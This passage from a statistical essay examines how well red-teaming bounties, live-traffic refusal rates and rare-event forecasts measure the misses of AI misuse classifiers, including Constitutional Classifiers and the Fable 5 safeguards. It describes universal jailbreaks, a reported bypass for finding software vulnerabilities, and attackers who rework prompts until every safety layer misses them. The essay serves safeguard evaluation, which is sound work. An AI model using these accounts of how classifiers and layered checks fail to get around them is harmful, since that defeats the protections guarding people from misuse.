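| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.11 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0.15 |

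The intervals are two-sided and treat each count as a Poisson number. The p-values come from the conditional test for comparing two rates. For the final system, the two campaigns produced 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the final system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries, or 22.2%. If it were no better than the older design, each vulnerability would have a 22.2% chance of belonging to it. The chance that at most one of the 14 does is

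0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 = 3.0% + 11.9% = 14.9%.

None of the three newer systems has a significantly lower vulnerability rate than the older design at the 5% level. The final system's observed rate is about a quarter of the older design's, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be up to 1.5 times the older design's. For the exchange classifier, the limit is 1.8 times. Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four, and its observed rate is the lowest. However, its one-sided upper bound is 24 vulnerabilities per million queries, compared with 18.5 for the two-stage cascade, because the cascade was tested on almost three times as many queries. The difference between those two systems is not significant in a direct test (p = 0.51).

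The final system's result would have been significant at the 0.05 level if red-teamers had found no vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries (p = 0.038). Because they found one, they needed about 293,000 queries to reach that level. For an 80% chance of showing that a new system halves the older system's vulnerability rate, they would have to send a little over 2 million queries to each system.

Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the p-value against the older design drops to 0.045. This is some evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but the comparison was chosen after seeing the results, and the p-value is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05. All of these calculations assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently. If a few skilled people found most of the 13, or if participants shared ideas, the intervals should be wider.

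### What the vulnerability rate measures

The rate in the table is the number of strategies that got answers to at least six questions, divided by the number of individual queries, so it is not a miss rate. The final system had one such vulnerability in 198,000 queries, but it did not necessarily catch the other 197,999. It may have let through many answers from strategies that worked on five questions or fewer. The model itself probably refused some of the other queries, and some may have been harmless.

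The rate also doesn't measure how much harm to expect. Someone with a working strategy can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness, and at least six of eight questions like those in the test will get through. For that person, the classifier's miss rate is at least 75%, however many queries it took to find the strategy.

The rate also depends on how attackers use their queries. In the final campaign, they sent about two a minute for an estimated 1,736 hours. If an attacker sends ten slight variations of every attempt, this multiplies the number of queries by ten but adds little to the chance of success, so the rate falls even though the classifier is no better.

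Cunningham and colleagues exclude participants for whom the classifiers refused at most 5% of queries, because they may have joined for reasons other than red-teaming. This is sensible, but it makes the denominator of the vulnerability rate depend on the classifier under test. A stricter classifier refuses more queries, so more participants are counted and the rate falls.

They defend the discovery rate as their main measure because the campaigns differed in size, and raw counts and discovery times depend more heavily on the amount of testing. They are right that comparing 13 with 1 would be unfair without the query totals. But dividing by queries assumes that the first thousand queries are as productive as the last thousand. If attackers learn as they go, a long campaign will have a higher rate than a short one against the same classifier, which would raise the older design's rate because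 its campaign was the longest of the four. If attackers find the easy weaknesses first, the longer campaign will have the lower rate.

The test changed halfway through the series. Before testing the two-stage cascade, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants the old ones with their marking schemes. They also raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, and stopped deducting queries from a credit allowance. Seeing the old questions and marking schemes should have helped attackers, but they may have wasted more queries once queries no longer used up credits. Lower rewards for narrower attacks may have discouraged people from submitting strategies that answered only six questions. The net effect could be in either direction.

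The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older design to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the first change matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The comparison between the older design and the exchange classifier is still less confounded than the later ones, because the questions and rewards were the same for both, but it has the largest p-value in the table.

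### Hours to a jailbreak

Discovery time is an intuitively appealing measure because a safeguard that takes weeks to break will deter more people than one that takes an afternoon. Red-teamers found four strategies that got the older design to answer all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. Only one such strategy was found for the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty found one for either of the last two systems. High-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find on the two-stage cascade, and the only one on the final system took 30.

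Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems, but a minimum tends to fall sharply as the number of discoveries grows. If discovery times on every system were exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 hours, the quickest of 13 discoveries would take 2.3 hours on average, while a single discovery would take 30. Ranking the systems by minimum time therefore largely repeats the ranking by number of vulnerabilities.

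The times also omit everyone who failed. A better measure divides the number of vulnerabilities found by all the hours spent. One vulnerability in 1,736 hours gives an upper bound of one per 366 hours. A group of similar attackers would have a 44% chance of finding a vulnerability in 1,000 hours at the observed rate, and a 93% chance at the upper bound. The paper gives total hours only for the final system, so we can't compare the four systems on this measure.

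### Attackers outside the bounty

No bounty participant found a strategy that got all eight questions answered on the two-stage cascade. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

By the rule of three, the bounty result puts an upper bound of 5.3 per million queries on the rate of strategies that answer all eight questions. The bound may be correct for people like the bounty participants, but it doesn't apply to experts with automated tools, who use a different mix of attacks.

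The final system's bounty record provides similar but weaker evidence. Nobody found a strategy that answered all eight questions, but the campaign was about a third as long, so the upper bound is 15 per million queries. The older design had four such strategies in 695,000 queries. If the final system were no better, there would still be a 37% chance of finding none in its 198,000 queries.

A miss can also arise outside the classifier. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks even when the classifier was sound. Unlike testing the classifier on stored exchanges, red-teaming the complete service gives a bound that covers such failures, provided that the service's configuration doesn't change afterwards.

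### Counting campaigns instead of queries

Kaur treats a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, so a second trial must start over with a different person or random seed and no information from the first.

On this view, the 198,000 queries against the final system count as one trial per independent person or team. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many there were. Suppose 50 people worked separately and one succeeded. The observed success rate would be 2% per person, with an upper bound of 9.1%. If the true rate were 2%, the chance that at least one of another 100 equally skilled attackers would succeed would be 87%.

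Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's opinion. The method compares two hypotheses, which for a classifier could be that it is weak or that it is acceptable. Let q1 be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a weak classifier and q0 the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A clean campaign then has probability 1 − q1 if the classifier is weak and 1 − q0 if it is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, n independent clean campaigns multiply the odds that the classifier is weak by the likelihood ratio

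[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n.

Kaur expresses this as evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds:

evidence = n × |log₂((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))|.

The table uses Kaur's values, which are illustrative, not measured. The last column applies them to a 50% prior probability that the classifier is weak.

| Clean result | q1 | q0 | Bits | Remaining probability that the classifier is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
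| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 | 44% |
| 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 10% |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 10% | 15.85 | 0.002% |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 | 12% |

A single clean campaign of a kind that nearly always breaks weak classifiers and rarely breaks acceptable ones provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean fixed prompts of the kind in the first row. Campaigns like those in the last row also have a high success rate against weak classifiers, but they break acceptable ones almost as often, so five clean campaigns provide less evidence than one in the second row. If q1 and q0 are equal, a clean result provides no evidence. This could happen if the testers count any answer on a sensitive topic as a success, because even a good classifier allows some of those answers.

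Testers can estimate q1 by running the same campaign against a positive control, a target they know to be weak. Test guns would have served this purpose in the New York subway pilot, which lacked them. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their red-teaming succeeds against those models. Without that figure, a clean result may mean either that the target is strong or that the testers were not good enough.

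The control also needs a reasonable number of trials. If a campaign breaks the control in all of five independent runs, the 95% lower bound on q1 is 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. With q0 at 10%, a clean campaign can then be relied on for only about 1 bit of evidence, not the 3.17 bits in the table. Establishing that q1 is at least 90% takes 29 successful runs in a row. A single campaign can provide strong evidence, but proving that it does requires much of the testing it would otherwise save.

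Estimating q0 is harder, because testers would need a classifier they already know is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on q0, which gives a lower limit on the evidence. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case q1 from the control is too high for the real target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar caution about its alignment tests, which check the model's own conduct. A revision six days after publication states that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

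The older version of Constitutional Classifiers is a rough positive control for Anthropic's bounty. Participants found four strategies that got it to answer all eight questions in 695,000 queries, so a campaign of 198,000 queries should find at least one about 68% of the time against an equally weak system. If an acceptable system would fail 5% of such campaigns, finding none against the final system provides log₂(0.95/0.32), or about 1.6 bits, of evidence that it is acceptable. This would lower the probability that the final system is as weak as the older one from 50% to 25%.

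But the two-stage cascade shows that the bounty can miss weaknesses that experts find. If the bounty had only a 20% chance of exposing that kind of weakness, a clean campaign would provide only 0.25 bits of evidence and lower a 50% belief in the weakness to 46%. q1 therefore has to be set for the weakness and attacker that worry the operator.

The likelihood ratio is also useful when a trial finds vulnerabilities. At the older design's observed rate, 198,000 queries should produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the probability of exactly one is 9%. At half that rate, the probability is 29%. The final system's single vulnerability is therefore about three times as likely if the system halved the older rate as if it made no difference. This is moderate evidence of improvement, which a reader could easily miss by looking only at the p-value of 0.15.

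The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the odds of danger start out even, this regulator should approve the release only if the evidence lowers them to 1:100 or less. Three clean campaigns with a q1 of 90% and a q0 of 10% would be enough. With fixed prompts, the regulator would need 915 clean prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

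### Better evidence on false alarms

Anthropic can measure false alarms far more precisely than misses. If the final system screened 10 million exchanges in its December 2025 test on live traffic, its 0.05% flag rate came from about 5,000 flags, and the upper bound on that rate is 2% above the estimate. The upper bound on its vulnerability rate is nearly five times the estimate.

The size of the drop in refusals depends mainly on the baseline. Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% for the first-generation system to 0.05%. But the version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues used in their red-teaming comparison refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so the reduction from that baseline is about a third.

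The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade had even lower refusal rates, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system therefore flags about 40% more traffic than the cascade, and this strictness could explain some of its lower vulnerability rate. The figures also come from different models and periods, so a difference of 0.014 percentage points may partly reflect what people were asking. The final system ran alongside the live service without blocking anything, so its rate doesn't include users who rephrase a refused question and trigger the classifier again.

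### Claude Fable 5's wider safety margin

In June 2026, Anthropic accepted many more false alarms to release a more capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities). When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The company has since changed the classifiers several times, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and *Made with Fable 5.1*.

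| Date in 2026 | Change | Evidence on false alarms | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 released | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No universal cyber jailbreak in over 1,000 bounty hours |
| 1 July | New cyber classifier | More benign coding requests flagged, no figure | One reported bypass blocked in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use research |
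| 1 September | Fable 5.1 released | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak |

Fable 5's launch figure of 5% counts sessions, while the 0.05% for the final Constitutional Classifiers system counts queries, so the hundredfold difference is not a direct comparison. If a session contained 20 queries and flags were independent, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would mean flags on about 0.26% of queries. Fable 5's classifiers also blocked almost all biology queries at launch, a much broader scope than that of the earlier classifiers, which targeted weapons.

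Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this extra coverage a safety margin. In statistical terms, it lowered the threshold for blocking. In its posts, Anthropic gives percentages for several effects on false alarms, but not for how many misses the wider margin prevents.

Whether a flag counts as a false alarm depends on the policy. In a separate post, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work, such as penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to test its defences. They should allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group is low-risk work that could help either attackers or defenders, and the classifiers block a large fraction of it as part of the safety margin. Blocking an authorised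 penetration tester is therefore correct under the policy, even though the tester means no harm. An outside auditor who labelled requests by the user's intentions would get a higher false-positive rate from the same traffic.

The policy on what to block can also change between measurements. Anthropic says in its introduction to Fable 5.1 that the new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer false positives. Later in the post, it describes the same change as about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 40 of them on vulnerability searches, and the new ones intervene 60 fewer times. Allowing the searches accounts for 40 of that drop without improving the classifier. Only the other 20 would show that the classifier had become more precise, a one-third reduction in the 60 interventions that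 weren't vulnerability searches.

The 85% figure for biology is similarly ambiguous. In August, Anthropic described it as the drop in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, the company applied it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two rates would fall by nearly the same proportion only if almost all fallbacks had come from such requests. Researchers' queries still trigger fallbacks, so the two drops probably don't match exactly.

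Users can help identify false alarms only if they know about them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic decided to make Fable 5's safeguards against frontier AI development visible to users, after first releasing them hidden. A spokesperson apologised for the original choice and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

### How much Fable 5's clean results support

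The launch bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, which gives an upper limit of one per 334 hours of similar work. But Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. The institute's testers probably succeed more often per hour than the average bounty participant, as the experts did with the two-stage cascade.

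In an external partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn cyber requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests the partner made. If each technique counts as one trial, 30 trials without a success put the upper bound on the success rate of similar techniques at 9.5%. Developers can train against public techniques most easily, so a new private technique may well be more likely to work.

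Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government imposed export controls after learning of their report. Anthropic suspended the model and trained a classifier to block the technique, which it says the classifier now does in over 99% of cases. Without the counts, readers can't tell how well the tests support that figure. If the classifier blocked 199 of 200 attempts, the observed rate is 99.5%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 2.35%. If it blocked 1,990 of 2,000, the bound is 0.85%, which would support a miss rate below 1%. Either bound would apply only to this technique, because the classifier was trained to recognise it.

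Whether the original bypass counts as a miss is debatable. Anthropic considers it a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Under that definition, the classifiers had still missed no dangerous requests. A tester who counted every answer the classifiers were supposed to block would have recorded a miss.

The definition of a serious failure has also shifted. At launch, Anthropic reported that it had found no universal jailbreak, but for Fable 5.1 it reported only that it had no evidence of one of critical severity. Critical is the highest of five levels on a draft scale that Anthropic proposed after redeploying Fable 5. Severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The Fable 5.1 result therefore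 does not rule out a jailbreak at the next level down, and the September post does not give the number of hours or attempts spent on testing.

A jailbreak's severity level depends partly on when it is scored. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have counted as severe then, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw. Two test campaigns a year apart could therefore produce different counts from identical jailbreaks, so pooling the counts would first require scoring both campaigns against the same set of available tools.

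Live traffic could eventually provide better evidence on misses. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false positives. Reviewers could in principle label random samples of it, although they would need a very large number of labels because misuse is so rare. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting eligible business customers avoid this retention, and it is preparing a system in which customers store the data and by default do any human review themselves. A bound based only on samples of the traffic Anthropic keeps would not cover misuse through those customers' accounts.

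## When the required miss rate is below what trials can show

Whether a bound is low enough depends on how many people will attack the detector, how often each will try, and what happens if an attempt succeeds. For the most severe harms, the required miss rate can be far lower than any practical number of trials could show.

### From one attempt to a year's expected harm

If a classifier misses a share f of attacks, someone who makes m independent attempts gets at least one past it with probability

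1 − (1 − f)^m.

With a miss rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The expected harm is this chance multiplied by the number of attackers and by the average harm that follows a success.

Suppose 50 people a year each make 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and 1 in 1,000 of those who get through goes on to cause a disaster. A 1% miss rate then leads to about 0.03 disasters a year, or one every 32 years. If the operator will accept only one every 1,000 years, at most 2% of the attackers may get through. Solving the formula for f gives a miss rate of 0.02%, and demonstrating a rate that low at 95% confidence takes about 14,800 trials without a miss.

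Limiting the number of attempts makes the target much easier to reach. If the operator bans each attacker after five attempts and can stop them from coming back, a miss rate of 0.4% is low enough, and 742 trials without a miss can show it.

The formula overstates the risk when attempts resemble one another. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) draws each harmful request's success rate from a beta distribution and compares attackers who try a new request each time with those who repeat the same one. Suppose the average success rate is 1%, but most requests almost never succeed and a few often do (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9). An attacker who switches requests still has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. An attacker who repeats one request has a 22% chance, and would need more than 200,000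 attempts to reach 63%.

Repeated attempts are more likely to get past the refusals that AI companies train into their models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74.0% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

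A language model judged the answers, and with so many samples, even a very low error rate can distort the results. If the judge wrongly marked 1 harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, that alone would produce at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of the questions. The judge seems to have done much better than this, because such an error rate would have put Olmo's figure at 63% or more. Most of the rise for Llama is therefore probably real, unless the judge made more mistakes on Llama's answers.

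### How much evidence the decision needs

The regulator in Kaur's example, who thinks an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, is one case of a general rule. If L is the ratio of those two costs, a clean result justifies release only if its likelihood ratio is at most

τ = 1 / (L × prior odds).

The table gives the number of clean, independent trials needed when the harm rate is either an unsafe value or an acceptable value half as high. The first row shows Kaur's figures, and the other rows use the same formula with different costs and prior odds.

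| Cost ratio L | Prior odds of unsafe to acceptable | τ | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 100 | 1 to 9 | 0.09 | 478 | 4,813 | 48,156 |
| 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 0.0001 | 1,829 | 18,407 | 184,193 |

Making the mistake a hundred times worse only doubles the number of trials needed, because that number grows with the logarithm of L. A harm rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the feasible maximum. With L at 100 and even prior odds, a test of that size with no failures can't justify release if the unsafe rate is below about 0.009%. Smaller tests can easily miss failures this rare. A model that causes harm in 0.01% of trials has a 95% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure, and a 37% chance of completing 10,000.

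The number of clean trials the formula requires depends on which harm rates count as unsafe and acceptable. The formula treats approving a model with a 1% harm rate as a serious mistake and approving one with a 0.5% rate as no mistake, although the second would cause half as much harm. Lowering the acceptable rate from 0.5% to 0.1% reduces the required number of clean trials from 915 to 509. A developer can therefore shorten the test by choosing a lower acceptable rate, so regulators should fix both rates before the test.

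### The limits of failure-free testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of flight-control software to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean no more than one per billion flight hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets this limit. By the rule of three, the test would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one computer. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and the test would have to start over after any change to the software.

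Littlewood and Strigini also put the argument in Bayesian terms. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of getting through another year. By the same reasoning, a detector that has caught 10,000 attacks in a row has a 50% chance of catching all of the next 10,000 and about a 1% chance of catching all of the next million. Both papers argued that confidence in an ultra-low failure rate has to come mostly from something other than testing. They did not claim that such systems must be unreliable.

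Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to add that other evidence without requiring a complete prior. Assessors state only what they can defend, for example that a design review makes them 90% sure the software has no fault that could cause a failure. The analyst then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the worst answer. In this example, after n clean trials the chance of another n clean trials is at least 97.4%, and the chance of another 10n is at least 92.7%. The flat prior gives about 50% and 9%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst cases of this sort for the probability that software will keep running without a failure.

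This works well for a simple shutdown system that engineers can check line by line. It helps much less with a misuse classifier, since nobody can be 90% sure that no prompt will ever get past a large neural network. If the assessors are only 10% sure of that, the guaranteed chance of another n clean trials falls to 48%.

Correlated tests weaken the reply further. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied nuclear plant protection and self-driving cars, and found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should not bother testing. Beyond some point, further success would make that assessor less confident. In some scenarios, a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with a few. This can happen because a long run without failures may mean that the failure rate is low, or that the tests are so alike that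 they all had to turn out the same way. A few scattered failures are evidence against the second explanation.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures in n trials cannot measure a failure probability far below 1/n. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out, the observed rate will almost always be zero whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. One alternative is to measure how close each trial came to a failure and extrapolate from the closest ones.

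Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for harmful responses. For each of m test queries, they first estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a randomly sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. It may be 1 in 1,000 for one query and 1 in a billion for another, even if the model refused both when tested once. They convert each probability to a score,

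ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The i-th highest of m scores is treated as one that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would reach. Next, they fit a straight line to these ten points:

ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b.

Finally, they extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. The forecast for the worst of those queries is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which corresponds to a probability of p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

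Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line gives a score of −2 for the top 1 in 100 and −1.5 for the top 1 in 1,000. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. Each further tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast is 6.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 19% for the worst of 100,000.

The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three distribution families. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of draws above a high score falls in a nearly straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues expect elicitation scores to behave this way, partly by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training. They have no proof of this, so the case for the method depends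 on how accurate its forecasts are.

To test it, they had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used the evaluation sets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment sets. For most tests they measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because a model can compute that in a single pass.

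The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when 900 queries were used to predict 90,000. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 2,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

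Errors were much smaller in a test closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They also found that the total risk across many queries can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

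A tester could apply the same idea to a detector using the scores it gives known attacks. If it flags all 1,000 attacks in a test, the tester can use the ten lowest scores to see how near it came to a miss and to forecast the lowest score among 100,000 similar attacks. A clean test with every score far above the threshold is therefore better evidence than one with several scores just above it, a difference that the rule of three ignores.

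Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, though they argue that billions of queries would need only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That seems optimistic, because the ten highest scores among 1,000 span only one order of magnitude, from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000. A forecast for a billion queries assumes that the line stays straight for another six orders of magnitude.

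### When the tail changes shape

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast's error into parts. Fitting a line to only a few points adds noise, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature makes the forecast too low if the scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off. The most dangerous error arises when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test happened to leave out, because the line then describes only the other kinds and the forecast is too low. A further error appears if the test and deployment draw on different populations.

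They demonstrated the missing-kind problem with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of them, while a deployment with 891 prompts usually contains at least one. If scores on common prompts poorly predict scores on the rare ones, no statistical method can recover the missing information from the common prompts.

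The forecasts were also too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a deployment of 2,050 prompts.

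Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. Without a safeguard, this training could improve the forecast by making the model more dangerous. In one run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. They prevent this by blocking training signals that would raise a prompt's risk. They tested the trained models only on kinds of prompt seen in training, so the method offers no protection against attacks nobody has thought of.

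The probability of one harmful sentence is also a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues address this by altering the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. This is importance sampling, which operators also use to choose live traffic for review. It can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

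The method requires access to the model's weights, and its smallest estimates are hard to check. Angell and colleagues compared their results with 10,000 ordinary samples per question. If none of those samples is harmful, the upper bound is 0.03%, which is far too high to confirm the estimate of 5 × 10^−12 they report for one question put to the model Phi-4. A harmless-looking rewording of that question raised the estimate to 0.15%, so an extremely low probability for one wording gives little assurance if attackers can choose another.

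*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers rarer events, estimating how often a model will produce a particular word when that happens between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Like Wu and Hilton's work, it assumes testers can specify the distribution of inputs, which for misuse depends on what attackers will do.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

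Operators often rely on several safeguards, such as the model's own refusals, a classifier for prompts and another for responses. If every layer checks every attack and any of them can block it, an attack succeeds only when all of them miss it. This differs from a two-stage classifier, where the second stage checks only what the first escalates, so each stage's misses add to the total.

Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01% if their errors were independent. In general, the share that both miss is

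f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂)),

where f₁ and f₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses.

| Correlation between misses | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that both layers miss | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.5% | 1% |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes the combined miss rate 11 times the product of the two layers' miss rates. If the correlation is unknown, the only guaranteed upper bound is the lower of the two miss rates, so the second layer might add nothing.

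Correlations like this arise easily because some attacks are harder than others. Suppose 10% of attacks are hard, and each layer misses a tenth of those but catches all the others. Each layer then misses 1% of all attacks. Even if the layers err independently on the hard attacks, 0.1% of all attacks get past both, ten times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks. Knight and Leveson found something similar in 1986 when they ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli objected on the same grounds to claims that redundant software could reach ultra-low failure rates.

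Testing each layer separately does not solve the problem. If each of two layers catches all of its own 299 test attacks, the upper bound on each miss rate is 1%. If the layers' errors are independent, these bounds can safely be multiplied to give a combined bound of 0.01%, but without that assumption the combined bound is still 1%. Showing 0.01% directly takes 29,956 attacks on the complete system, all of them caught.

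Testers can measure the overlap by collecting the attacks that get past the first layer and running only those through the second. The only saving is that the second layer runs less often. If the first layer misses 1% of attacks, testers need about 5,900 attacks to collect 59 that get through. If the second layer catches all 59, the bound on the combined miss rate is about 0.05%, the same as for 5,900 clean trials of the complete system. Red-teamers could find the 59 faster by attacking the first layer alone, but then the bound would apply only to the kinds of attack they found.

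Attackers can also raise the correlation. Someone who sees only whether the complete system answered will keep changing a prompt until all the layers miss it.

### A safety case based on effort

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which takes this definition from a British defence standard, distinguishes arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability from arguments that safeguards control it. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a safeguards argument for a hypothetical model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They estimate how much time an attacker would need to get past the safeguards, and whether that would make the attacker give up, instead of trying to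 show a tiny miss rate.

The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each person has had answered after each hour of work. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is compared with the answer from the same model without safeguards. These records give a curve for each red-teamer of requests answered against time spent.

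Account bans need separate treatment, because banning red-teamers would interrupt the test. Instead, the system tells them when it would have banned them, and the developer adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. Another team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks. This is better than multiplying the miss rates of the classifier and the ban system, because bans depend on flagged requests. A jailbreak that the classifier never flags leads to no ban, and the main test records that correctly.

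An "uplift model" then turns effort into risk. Its basic formula is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

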